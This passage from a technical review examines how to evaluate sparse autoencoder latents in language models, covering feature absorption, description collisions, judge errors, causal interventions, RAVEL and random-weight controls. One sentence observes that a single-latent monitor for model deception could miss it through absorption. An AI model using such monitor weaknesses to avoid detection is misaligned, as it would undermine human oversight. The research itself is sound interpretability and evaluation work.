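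Huang and colleagues found almost no effect of dictionary size when they held k fixed, which seems to conflict with the decline that Tian and colleagues saw in larger dictionaries. The experiments differ too much to tell whether the findings really conflict. Huang and colleagues used between 3,072 and 12,288 latents and left the rarest latents out of their averages, while the largest SAEs in Tian and colleagues' earlier study had about a million latents and mostly did not use TopK.

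Huang and colleagues also added a training objective that keeps a text's active latents ranked above their close competitors on the paraphrase. This raised the sensitivity of the rarer latents by 8.83 percentage points on new texts, with little change in reconstruction. Because the objective rewards almost exactly what the test measures, the gain does not show that descriptions became more accurate. Paraphrasing is also the wrong test for latents that encode particular wording, as they acknowledge.

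### Feature splitting and absorption

Training for sparsity can also make a latent insensitive. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this using the first letter of a word, which a computer can label without error. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that asked for the first letter of a word such as "dog" and collected the activations on that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and looked for the latents whose directions were closest to the probe's.

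In *feature splitting*, several latents divide a concept among them, as with the prefix "a". In one SAE, one latent was active on words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another on words beginning with an uppercase "L". The remedy is again to describe each latent more exactly or to test the two as a group.

*Feature absorption*, which left the latent for female words inactive on "Lily", is harder to notice because its exceptions follow no pattern a reader would expect. In another SAE, a latent that appeared to stand for "starts with S" was active on most such words but not on "short". A second latent was active on "short" and its variants. Its direction was about a fifth as closely aligned with the "S" probe as the first latent's, but it was about five times as active on "short" as the first latent was on other S words, so it contributed roughly as much of the "S" direction to the reconstruction.

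The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present. With one latent for each direction, both latents have activation 1 and the L1 penalty is 2λ. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the word perfectly with an activation of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. The "starts with S" latent then has to be inactive on "short", or the reconstruction would contain too much "S". Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect with artificial data. An SAE recovered four independent features perfectly, but when one feature appeared only together with another, the latent for the more general feature became inactive whenever the specific one was present.

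An inactive latent therefore does not show that the concept is absent from the model. On "short", the linear probe still detected the "S". Ablating the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, and this effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "S" direction from the latent. The model had the information and used it while the latent labelled "starts with S" was inactive. Lamsiyah and colleagues draw the same general conclusion about splitting and absorption. Anyone monitoring a model for deception with a single latent would risk missing it in the same way. They could check an inactive latent against a linear probe if they had labelled examples.

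To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues first grouped the split latents for each letter, adding a latent if it raised the F1 score (an average of precision and sensitivity) by more than 0.03. They then looked for words on which the whole group was inactive but the probe was correct. They counted such a word as a case of absorption if one latent outside the group had by far the largest ablation effect and was aligned with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words that the probe classified correctly.

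They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. The true rate is probably higher, because the measure misses cases where several latents share the absorbed concept or where the main latent is only weakly active. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, by which point the model has already copied the letter information to a later token. *Tree SAE* (2026) still relies on the same first-letter tests and thresholds. These tests are convenient because a word's spelling gives the correct label, but estimates of how often absorption affects concepts such as deception or bias are still largely extrapolated from spelling.

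### One description for many latents

A description with high precision and sensitivity may still fit other latents equally well. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1 per cent of the latents shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 latents. Identifying one latent among 722 takes 9.5 bits of information, and the labels supplied 6.65 bits on average, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven latents.

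An ordinary auto-interp score cannot reveal this, because it compares a description with one latent at a time. Two latents that are active on the same texts and have the same description receive the same score, which can be high.

The 82.1 per cent figure overstates the problem for any single SAE because it counts matches between different layers and between the two models, whereas distinctiveness only requires a description to pick out a latent within its own dictionary. More than half of the repeated labels occur in at least two layers. Many of the labels also concern the grammar of nouns and verbs, where one would expect overlap. The experts' notes on some "plural nouns" latents mention algebra, scientific writing or particular sentence positions, so those short labels left out distinctions the experts had seen.

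McCann did not measure how often machine-written descriptions collide, though he expects them to do worse. Comparing exact wording would not settle this, since automated descriptions are often a full sentence long and two models can phrase the same idea differently. His simpler remedy, which divides a description's score by the number of latents that share it, has the same weakness, because changing "plural nouns" to "nouns in the plural" would restore the full score.

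His other proposal, the *discrimination score*, does not depend on wording. For each latent, the evaluator finds its neighbours, the latents most often active on the same texts. The evaluator then pairs a text that activates only the latent under test with one that activates only a neighbour, and asks the judge which fits the description better. Suppose the latent responds to Arabic script and its neighbour to all other non-Latin scripts. The description "Arabic script" would let the judge choose correctly every time, but "non-Latin script" would fit both texts and score about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, McCann estimates that the test would take about 32 times as much computation as an ordinary detection score. He has not yet run it.

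### Errors of the judge, and tests without descriptions

All these scores except those based on activations alone also depend on the judging model. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate 81 descriptions, and the human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores. Smaller judges gave lower scores, so results from different judges are not directly comparable. Tian and colleagues inspected latents with high sensitivity but low auto-interp scores and found that most looked interpretable, which suggests that the low scores were mainly noise. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* also found considerable variation across repeated evaluations of the same SAE.

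A judge's mistakes matter most for rare latents. In the earlier example, the calculation would still give a sensitivity of 2 per cent if the description were perfect but the judge wrongly applied it to 5 per cent of the inactive tokens. An evaluator can estimate the judge's error rates from a sample that people have labelled and correct for them. Even with an error-free judge, it would be unclear what a good score means, because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that SAEs with some weights frozen at random values scored almost as well on auto-interp as fully trained ones.

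Some methods reduce the dependence on a judge. *SFAL* (Mercorio, Pallucchini and colleagues, 2025) converts descriptions into numerical representations of their meaning and checks whether latents with similar descriptions also tend to be active together. This takes little enough computation to use on large dictionaries. However, it tests the descriptions collectively, and related latents can be active together even if some of their descriptions are wrong in detail.

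Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, train a language model to describe a latent when they add the latent's decoder direction to the model's activations, so they don't need to collect activating texts for each new latent. The training examples come from Neuronpedia, a public collection of latents and descriptions, which they filtered because the quality varied so much. On latents that passed the same filter but were not used in training, their best version agreed with the Neuronpedia description 52 per cent of the time. They acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove a description correct, since the Neuronpedia descriptions are themselves inferred from activating texts. The new descriptions therefore need the same tests as any others.

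Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, use texts labelled by concept instead of descriptions. They measure how much a latent's distribution of activations differs from one concept to another. By this measure, SAEs separated concepts better than neurons did in the two language models tested. The method works only for concepts that someone has already labelled.

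## Testing what a latent does inside the model

A description can predict exactly when a latent is active and still be wrong about what the latent does. The encoder determines when a latent is active, but the latent's effect depends on its decoder direction and how the model's later layers respond to that direction. Nothing in training makes this effect match the meaning of the text that activates the latent. A latent active on city names might make country names or the word "mayor" more likely, or it might have no effect. Researchers have to change the latent and observe the output to find out.

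Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found that a latent's decoder direction can match a feature that its encoder fails to detect, even in a toy model whose true features are known. The model compressed 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal paired each of the 22 with the latent whose decoder direction was closest to it, and called the latent causally inert if it was never active on 500 inputs containing only that feature. In a good TopK SAE, 2 of the 22 latents were inert, although their decoder directions matched the features almost exactly. In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 were inert. The abstract describes this as 77 per cent of the features that passed the usual threshold for a match, but the paper reports that only one of the 17 passed it. When Bal retrained the poor SAE, 18 features passed the threshold and 3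 of their latents were inert.

The two inert latents in the good SAE arose because the toy model had stored some features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the SAE gave each of these pairs one latent. Because a latent cannot be negative, it was active for one feature of the pair and never for the other. Bal could still produce the other feature in the output by forcing the latent to a negative value, which the encoder never does. A sensitivity test on ordinary inputs would reveal such a latent, but a comparison of directions would not.

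### The error-preserving edit

The obvious way to change a latent is to edit the sparse code, decode it and pass the result to the rest of the model. This also discards everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Let h be the activation (x in the earlier formulas), with reconstruction Dz + c. The reconstruction error is

e = h − (Dz + c)

If the researcher changes the code from z to z′ and adds the error back, the new activation is

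h′ = Dz′ + c + e = h + D(z′ − z)

To ablate latent i, the researcher subtracts its contribution from the model's activation h, which gives h′ = h − zᵢdᵢ, where zᵢ is the latent's activation and dᵢ is its decoder direction. The offsets cancel, so only the edited latents change h.

In the red, green and blue example, the activation was (1, 0.2), the code was (1, 0, 0) and the reconstruction was (1, 0), so the error was (0, 0.2). Suppose the model's output is the activation's first number plus five times its second, and a researcher wants to know what the red latent contributes.

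| Activation passed to the later layers | Value | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0.2) | 2 | |
| Reconstruction, nothing edited | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| Reconstruction, red ablated | (0, 0) | 0 | −2 |
| Error preserved, red ablated | (0, 0.2) | 1 | −1 |

Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction makes the red latent look twice as important as it is, because half of the change comes from dropping the SAE's reconstruction error.

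*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) sometimes uses another remedy, comparing the edited reconstruction with the unedited one. This also gives −1 in the table. The two methods can disagree when the later layers are not linear. Suppose the model subtracts 1 from the output above and replaces negative results with zero. Ablating red with the error preserved lowers the output from 1 to 0, but both reconstructions give 0, so comparing them suggests that red does nothing. The error-preserving edit is better for claims about the model because it starts from the model's actual activation.

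Reconstruction error can be large enough to hide the effect of any latent. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal measured it layer by layer in Llama-3-8B while working on certifying an SAE as a stand-in for the model. Replacing the activations at layer 4 with the SAE's reconstructions raised the average loss from 5.3 to 15.7 bits per token, close to the 17.0 bits of a uniform guess, and the most likely next token stayed the same less than 1 per cent of the time. At layer 30, the loss was 6.2 bits and the most likely token stayed the same 67 per cent of the time. For layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, the certificate would fail however much test data they collected. Some of the error may come from keeping a fixed number of latents per token, which not every SAE was trained to do. The results varied much less between layers in GPT-2 Small. Because the variation between layers differs by model, an evaluator has to measure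 the error at the layer under test.

### Four controls

Preserving the error removes one source of confusion. Lamsiyah and colleagues list four controls that address others.

- *Null edits.* The researcher runs the whole procedure with z′ = z. Any change in the output then comes from the procedure itself. In the example, a null edit changes the output by −1 if the reconstruction replaces the activation, and by 0 if the researcher preserves the error.
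- *Edits of matched size.* The researcher makes an equally large change using other latents. If the output changes just as much, the model is reacting to the disturbance and not to the latent's meaning.
- *Natural replacement values.* The researcher sets the latent to a value it takes on real text, such as its value in another prompt. Zero is an unusual value for a latent that is nearly always active, and no latent is ever negative. The error-preserving edit does not guarantee a natural activation.
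- *Off-target effects.* The researcher also measures outputs that should stay the same if the description is right.

Hoang and colleagues used matched controls to test latents in Gemma-2-2B that were active on nearly all prompts for a given task. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to arbitrary pairs of words, and the model has to give the right label when a pair reappears among distractors. They kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, then ablated nine latents of a TopK SAE at once while preserving the SAE's reconstruction error. Accuracy fell from 100 to 18.4 per cent. When they instead ablated nine other latents with similar activation frequency and strength, accuracy averaged 93.6 per cent across twenty such control sets. Their smallest effect was for a ReLU SAE on a copying task, where accuracy fell to 95.7 per cent, compared with 98.3 per cent for the controls.

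### RAVEL: changing one attribute and leaving the others

The benchmark RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models, 2024) includes off-target effects in its score. For example, a language model should complete "The city of Paris is located in the country of" with "France", and the same prompt about Tokyo with "Japan". The researcher copies the values of selected latents from the model's run on the Tokyo prompt into its run on the Paris prompt. The *cause* score measures how often the answer changes to "Japan". The *isolation* score measures how often the model's answers about the city's other attributes, such as its continent (Europe) and language (French), stay the same.

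Neither the cause score nor the isolation score means much without the other. Copying the entire activation would change the continent and the language along with the country, while copying nothing would change none of them. Averaging the two scores could give both of these useless edits 0.5, so evaluators should publish the scores separately.

The SAEBench version of RAVEL, which Hoang and colleagues used, chooses latents by training a mask that keeps or drops each one. For the country attribute, the mask kept 12,900 of about 65,000 latents in a ReLU SAE, 2,828 in a TopK SAE and 3,654 in a Matryoshka SAE. Many of the kept latents probably do little, since 5,185 of the 12,900 ReLU latents had a measurable effect in fewer than eight of the sampled contexts.

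The mask does not use the latents' descriptions, so a good RAVEL score means that some set of latents separates country from continent and language, but not that a latent described as "France" controls the answer "France". To test that, the evaluator would have to choose the latents by their descriptions and then measure cause and isolation.

### Supervised dictionaries as a reference point

An SAE's score on a control test is hard to interpret without knowing how well any dictionary could do. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) therefore build a dictionary from labelled examples and use it as the standard. Their task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Earlier research identified the attention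 heads (the components that move information between tokens) that GPT-2 Small uses to solve this task, and found that three attributes matter: the indirect object, the repeated name and the order of the names.

They give each value of each attribute its own direction. For Mary as the indirect object, the direction is

u(Mary) = E[h | the indirect object is Mary] − E[h]

which is the average activation on prompts with that indirect object, minus the average over all prompts. An activation is then approximately the overall average plus three directions, one for each attribute. To change the indirect object from Mary to Alice, the researcher adds u(Alice) − u(Mary). They subject this dictionary and the SAEs to three tests.

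*Sufficiency and necessity.* Both tests use the logit difference, the log-probability of the correct name minus that of the repeated name, which averages about 3.3 in the unmodified model. The sufficiency test replaces the activations with reconstructions and calculates the share of the logit difference that remains. The necessity test removes the reconstruction and keeps only the average activation plus the error. If the error contains nothing useful, the model should do as badly as with the average activation alone. For example, if the logit difference were 0.3 with the average alone and 0.9 with the average plus the error, the necessity score would be 1 − (0.9 − 0.3)/(3.3 − 0.3) = 0.8.

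*Control.* They change an attribute by removing or adding at most two latents, then check whether the model predicts the same next token as it does when given the real activation from a prompt with that attribute changed. They also measure how much of the reconstruction the edit removes. Without this measurement, an SAE with a separate latent for every combination of names and order could pass by swapping one latent for another, which overwrites all three attributes at once.

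*Interpretability.* They score each latent against a fixed list of interpretations based on the three attributes and keep the interpretation with the highest F1 score. Many latents score above 0.8. They then repeat the control test, choosing latents by how well they match the attribute value instead of how close the edit comes to the target activation. Unlike the first version, this one tests semantic faithfulness, because it succeeds only if the latents that detect an attribute also control it.

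Plain ReLU SAEs trained on the task's own sentences did well on sufficiency and necessity but were much worse than the supervised dictionary at controlling the model. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) therefore concluded in an earlier version of the paper that SAEs fell short. The later version added TopK SAEs and gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. Both types came close to the supervised dictionary, especially when the researchers could choose latents regardless of meaning. An SAE whose decoder was frozen at its random starting values did significantly worse.

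These conditions were favourable because the successful SAEs were trained only on sentences of this type, and the TopK SAE kept three latents per activation, the number of attributes in the supervised dictionary. ReLU SAEs trained on general web text, which is closer to normal use, did poorly on both reconstruction and control. Makelov and colleagues suspect this is because general web text fits the task much less well than the task's own sentences. According to the earlier version, when two attributes were present in the same activation, even the SAEs trained on those sentences tended to learn the one with the larger magnitude, including when the other mattered to the answer and was only slightly weaker.

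### Descriptions of a latent's effect on the output

An intervention can test more of a latent's description when the description is output-based. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite 2025 work on such descriptions by Gur-Arieh and others. The method that takes the least compute is to multiply the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into logits, the scores behind its next-token probabilities. The tokens with the highest results are the ones the latent would promote if its direction passed through the later layers unchanged.

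That assumption is weaker in early layers, because more computation follows them. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal gave Llama-3-8B a short argument whose next word should be "silent". One of the most active latents at layer 24 produced the list "silent, silence, quiet", while one at layer 12 produced "isses, /full, ARRIER". The contrast is consistent with this, though they show only two prompts. An evaluator can avoid the assumption by changing the latent, running the whole model and recording which tokens become more or less likely.

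In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest kind of output prediction. They selected latents whose direction closely matched the model's own representation of one token, then ablated each with the error preserved and measured that token's logit. In 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE, the logit fell significantly more than when they ablated other latents of similar strength. Removing any latent that points towards a token might lower that token's logit, so they also tried controls that were equally well aligned with a token. The result held in eight of nine cases.

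However, "necessary" is a strong word for these effects, many of which were small. In the largest category, content nouns, ablating a latent lowered the logit of its noun by 0.063 on average, and only 13 per cent of the latents changed the logit by more than 0.1. Latents for numbers and digits had a larger effect, with an average fall of 0.52. Effects were also much larger in late layers than in early ones. In one set of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the average fall was 0.26 in the last quarter of the layers and 0.02 in the first. A single threshold for deciding whether a latent has the predicted effect would therefore favour latents near the output.

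A list of tokens can also be the wrong kind of description. Hoang and colleagues distinguish latents tied to a fixed piece of information, such as a city's country, from latents that support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying. They ablated each latent in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. If vᵢ is the list of changes in context i, scaled to length 1, then the consistency of the latent's effect is

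C = the average of vᵢ · vₖ over all pairs of different contexts

C is 1 if the ablation always changes the logits in the same proportions, and close to 0 if the changes are unrelated.

Few latents had consistent effects. Only 25 of the 10,632 country latents with enough data changed the logits along a single direction. Between 14 and 36 per cent, depending on the SAE design, had effects that varied within a few directions. For the latents active in copying and similar tasks, the researchers could assign a pattern in only 80 of 239 cases, and 74 of those were diffuse. These figures come from one layer of one model, and the cutoffs between patterns are partly a matter of choice.

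We would expect a latent that supports copying to have diffuse effects, since copying "apple" and copying "car" promote different tokens. Diffuse effects don't necessarily mean that the description is false, but they do affect how to test it. In the working definition, the effect claim concerns the average change in some measure Y. A copying latent will have an average effect close to zero if Y is the logit of "apple", but it can have a large and consistent effect if Y is the logit of whichever word should be copied in each prompt.

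### How a successful edit can mislead

Even an edit with exactly the predicted effect may not work through the model's own mechanism. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from a separate 2024 paper by Makelov and others on activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one prompt to another. In the three-number example used earlier to introduce reliance, the activation is (p, q, r) and the output is q + r. Input A has activation (2, 0, 1) and input B has (0, 0, 0). Patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from A into B gives B the same output as A by changing q, although A's output comes from r.

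The algebra shows how. Let Δ be A's activation minus B's, and let w = (0, 1, 1) be the weights of the output. Patching along v changes the output by

(w · v)(v · Δ) = (1/√2)(2/√2) = 1

The factor v · Δ is non-zero only because of p, and w · v is non-zero only because of q. The patch therefore creates a connection between p and q that the unmodified model never makes.

Ablation can mislead in the same way. On input A, the latent contributes (1, 1, 0) to the activation. Subtracting this leaves (1, −1, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. The latent now appears both sufficient and necessary for the model's answer, although r produced that answer and neither edit changed r.

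A researcher can detect the problem in two ways. The first is to compare edited activations with natural ones. The ablation sets q to −1, which neither input produces, so the comparison would suggest a problem. The second is to split the direction and patch each part separately. Patching either part alone leaves the output at 0, because the output does not depend on p and q is the same for both inputs. If neither part has an effect but their combination does, the edit has created a connection that was not there. Splitting a direction is harder in a real model, where later layers are not linear and a part that has no effect on one component may affect another.

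### When an ablation changes nothing

A model can use a latent and still give the same answer without it. Suppose the output is the larger of two numbers, both equal to 1, and each comes from a different latent. Ablating either latent leaves the output at 1, while ablating both reduces it to 0. Real models also have backups. When researchers disable the attention heads that usually copy the name in GPT-2 Small during the indirect object task, other heads take over.

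Cho, Wu and colleagues found signs of redundancy in the LlamaScope SAEs. After they ablated a latent for a single token, they read the token's rank from the activation at the same layer. The rank stayed within twice its earlier value for 96 to 98 per cent of LlamaScope latents, compared with 62 to 71 per cent for the GemmaScope SAEs on two Gemma 2 models. The rest of the activation evidently still held most of the information about the token. It is less clear that the SAEs are responsible for the gap, because the two sets of SAEs belong to different language models.

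The usual remedy is to ablate a group of latents together, as Hoang and colleagues did with their nine latents. They point out that a large joint effect does not mean that each latent is necessary. The experiment also needs control groups of the same size, because removing enough latents of any kind will damage the model.

An ablation can also have no effect because the latent was already inactive, as in Bal's toy model, since subtracting zero changes nothing whatever the latent's role. Evaluators should therefore report the latent's average effect together with the share of test contexts in which it was active.

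### What an intervention can establish

With the error preserved and the four controls in place, an intervention shows how much changing a latent from one value to another changes a particular output. This is enough to confirm or reject the effect claim in the working definition, provided that the evaluator recorded the predicted output before making the edit. The result applies only to the contexts and SAE tested, since another SAE trained on the same model may divide the same information differently.

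To show that a model relies on a latent, a researcher needs evidence about the unmodified model. The latent's natural variation, and not only an imposed value, must affect the output, and the intermediate steps must change as they do when the input itself changes. In the three-number example, an edit that worked through the model's own mechanism would have changed r. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that a claim about a circuit (a chain of latents that affect one another) requires testing each proposed link. In the indirect object task, researchers had mapped the relevant attention heads before anyone tested an SAE on them, so they knew which intermediate steps to check. Most latents have no such map, so an evaluator can report a measured effect but cannot say whether the model relies on the latent.

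## Comparing with random and retrained autoencoders

An SAE that had learned nothing about the language model might still get an auto-interp score well above 0.5, which is what a judge would get by guessing. Crediting a score of 0.88 to the SAE's training therefore requires building such an SAE and scoring it in the same way. Researchers have done this by holding part of the SAE at random values, and by training SAEs on language models with random weights. They have also retrained SAEs from different random starts to see whether the same latents reappear.

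### Artificial data with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. For the features, they drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and they built each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained SAEs of four designs, each with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so that the size and sparsity matched the data. They measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest decoder direction. The similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

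When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200 at a cosine similarity above 0.8, and the JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none, although all three explained about 67 per cent of the variance. In a second version, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others, which is closer to what researchers see in real SAEs. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance in this version, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent.

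Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. In data of this kind, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all occurrences, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing most of the features. Explained variance also did not distinguish the designs, since TopK had the same score as the others but recovered about five times as many features.

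The experiment is weaker evidence of how much a real SAE misses. Korznikov and colleagues made the features independent and argue that the correlations in real models would make recovery harder. TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark that includes correlations. But the artificial problem may be harder than the real one in another respect, because about 20 features share 100 dimensions, while the team's SAEs on a real model used 160 latents in 2,304 dimensions. TopK also lost its advantage on that model.

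### Freezing part of the autoencoder

On real language models, where recovery cannot be measured, the team instead compared trained SAEs with three controls.

- *Frozen decoder*: the directions that the latents write stay at random values, and the encoder learns as usual.
- *Frozen encoder*: the directions that the latents read stay at random values, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
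- *Soft-frozen decoder*: the directions that the latents write can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The team added the third control after noticing that one SAE already explained 80 per cent of the variance after 5 per cent of the training steps, when most of its decoder directions had barely moved. By the end of training, it explained 86 per cent. They suspected that SAEs reach good scores by making small adjustments to random directions.

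According to the paper's abstract, the controls match trained SAEs on auto-interp (0.87 against 0.90), on probing with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72) and on RAVEL, the test of changing one attribute while leaving others alone (0.73 against 0.72). These figures take the best control for each measure. No single control did this well on everything, as the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show:

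| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The close match with the trained SAE comes from the soft-frozen decoder on RAVEL but from the fully frozen decoder on probing. The gaps also look smaller than they are, because guessing scores 0.5 on probing and an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5 on RAVEL. Measured from 0.5, the fully frozen decoder achieved 87 per cent of the trained SAE's gain on probing but only 25 per cent on RAVEL. The frozen encoder achieved a little over 60 per cent on each.

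On auto-interp, the soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.88 and the trained one 0.90. The frozen encoder did much worse, with about 30 per cent of its latents scoring above 0.7. These figures come from a single training run and 200 latents per SAE. Half of each test set was randomly chosen inactive texts, which makes the test easy for any SAE.

"Match" is therefore too strong for most of these results. Across two models and three layers, Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons on each measure. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for single-latent probing and in 20 for RAVEL. With only three training runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons can't be treated as ties. Some of the close results on RAVEL are also uninformative. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.51 and the controls scored between 0.49 and 0.51, all close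 to the score of an edit that does nothing.

Even so, the controls did far better than many researchers would have expected. Their probing result is partly due to the number of latents. Among 73,728 random latents, some will separate positive from negative reviews by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this by comparing each latent with an artificial copy that has similar correlations but no connection to the labels. For sentiment, only 129 of 512 latents passed this test.

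### How much the controls could learn

The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than its name suggests. In a space of n dimensions, the best of m random directions has a cosine with any given target of roughly

√(2 ln m / n)

The closest of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.1 with a target direction, which is an angle of 84 degrees. A fully frozen decoder can do no better. The soft-frozen decoder must keep each direction's cosine with its starting position at 0.8 or above, so it can turn each one by up to 37 degrees. Turning the closest direction straight towards the target reduces the angle to 47 degrees and raises the cosine to 0.68. Even a direction that starts perpendicular to the target can reach 0.6. Two unrelated directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen decoder can learn a good deal about what the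 model represents.

Korznikov and colleagues instead calculate that the chance of an arbitrary target lying within the permitted range of any starting direction is below 1 in 10³¹⁵, and conclude that the control's strong performance cannot come from aligning with features. The calculation rules out an exact match with the target, but not a partial one.

Their results with tighter limits are better evidence. When they required each decoder direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its starting direction, the highest cosine a latent could reach with a given target fell to about 0.41. Explained variance dropped from 0.79 to 0.69, but the single-latent probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the RAVEL score from 0.73 to 0.68. These two scores depend surprisingly little on how closely the decoder directions can match anything in the model.

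Both decoder controls can score well on auto-interp and probing partly because their encoders can still learn useful activation patterns, and these two metrics use only the encoder's activations. The frozen encoder is the appropriate control for claims about when a latent is active, and it is also the control with clearly worse auto-interp scores. The fully frozen decoder is the appropriate control for claims that a latent's direction matches something in the model, and it did poorly on RAVEL at the one layer where the trained SAE did well.

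A random decoder can also reconstruct more than one might expect. If an encoder could always choose the random direction closest to the unexplained remainder, each choice would remove nearly 1 per cent of the remaining squared length, and 160 choices would explain about three-quarters of the original. The actual frozen decoder explained 43 per cent when its directions were drawn uniformly, and 57 per cent when they were drawn to follow the spread of the model's activations. The results in the table use the second method, so even the fully frozen decoder contains some information about the model.

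Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend reporting the gap between an SAE and the controls separately for each measure. The results support their position. A good score alone is poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's features, but the results don't show that training adds nothing.

These results also don't show that the descriptions are false. A latent with a random encoder direction can respond consistently to expressions of time, in which case "expressions of time" describes it correctly.

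### Autoencoders trained on random language models

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of each model with random weights. One version used the weights from before training. Others replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either including the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the model's input) or keeping the embeddings as trained.

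In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest model, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that auto-interp distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

This control isolates what the language model learned in training. A random model has learned nothing about language, but it still gives the same token a similar activation each time, and an SAE can detect this consistency. Heap and colleagues confirmed that the consistency matters by giving every token a new random embedding each time it occurred, which reduced the fuzzing scores almost to chance.

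They suggest two reasons why the activations of a random model might suit an SAE. First, the text may already have a sparse structure, which random layers preserve. If an input is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, a combination of new directions with the same sparse code. Second, random layers may make their inputs sparser. Experiments with toy networks gave some support to both reasons, and the researchers leave open which matters more.

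The latents from trained and random models did differ in how many tokens they responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy,

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t. H is 0 for a latent active on only one token and 3 bits for a latent equally active on eight. In trained models, average entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the latents there respond to more abstract properties. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. Entropy is informative only alongside a description score, since it was also high when the researchers fed the model random embeddings.

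"The word 'Paris'" could be an accurate description of a latent in a random model, so the control matters most when a description names something more abstract, such as "European capitals". An evaluator can then check whether the latent responds to the concept or only to one or two tokens that a random model would also separate. Heap and colleagues claim only that average auto-interp scores cannot show that SAEs capture anything beyond what a random model contains, not that SAEs fail to do so.

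### Training the same autoencoder again

If an SAE finds the features that a model uses, a second training run should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder's. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

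The SAEs shared 42 per cent of 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M and 30 per cent of about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Comparing more runs raised the proportion shared only slowly. Across nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the latents in each SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

The overlap between retrained SAEs depends on their design and settings. ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90 per cent of latents in common. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and higher values of k reduced it.

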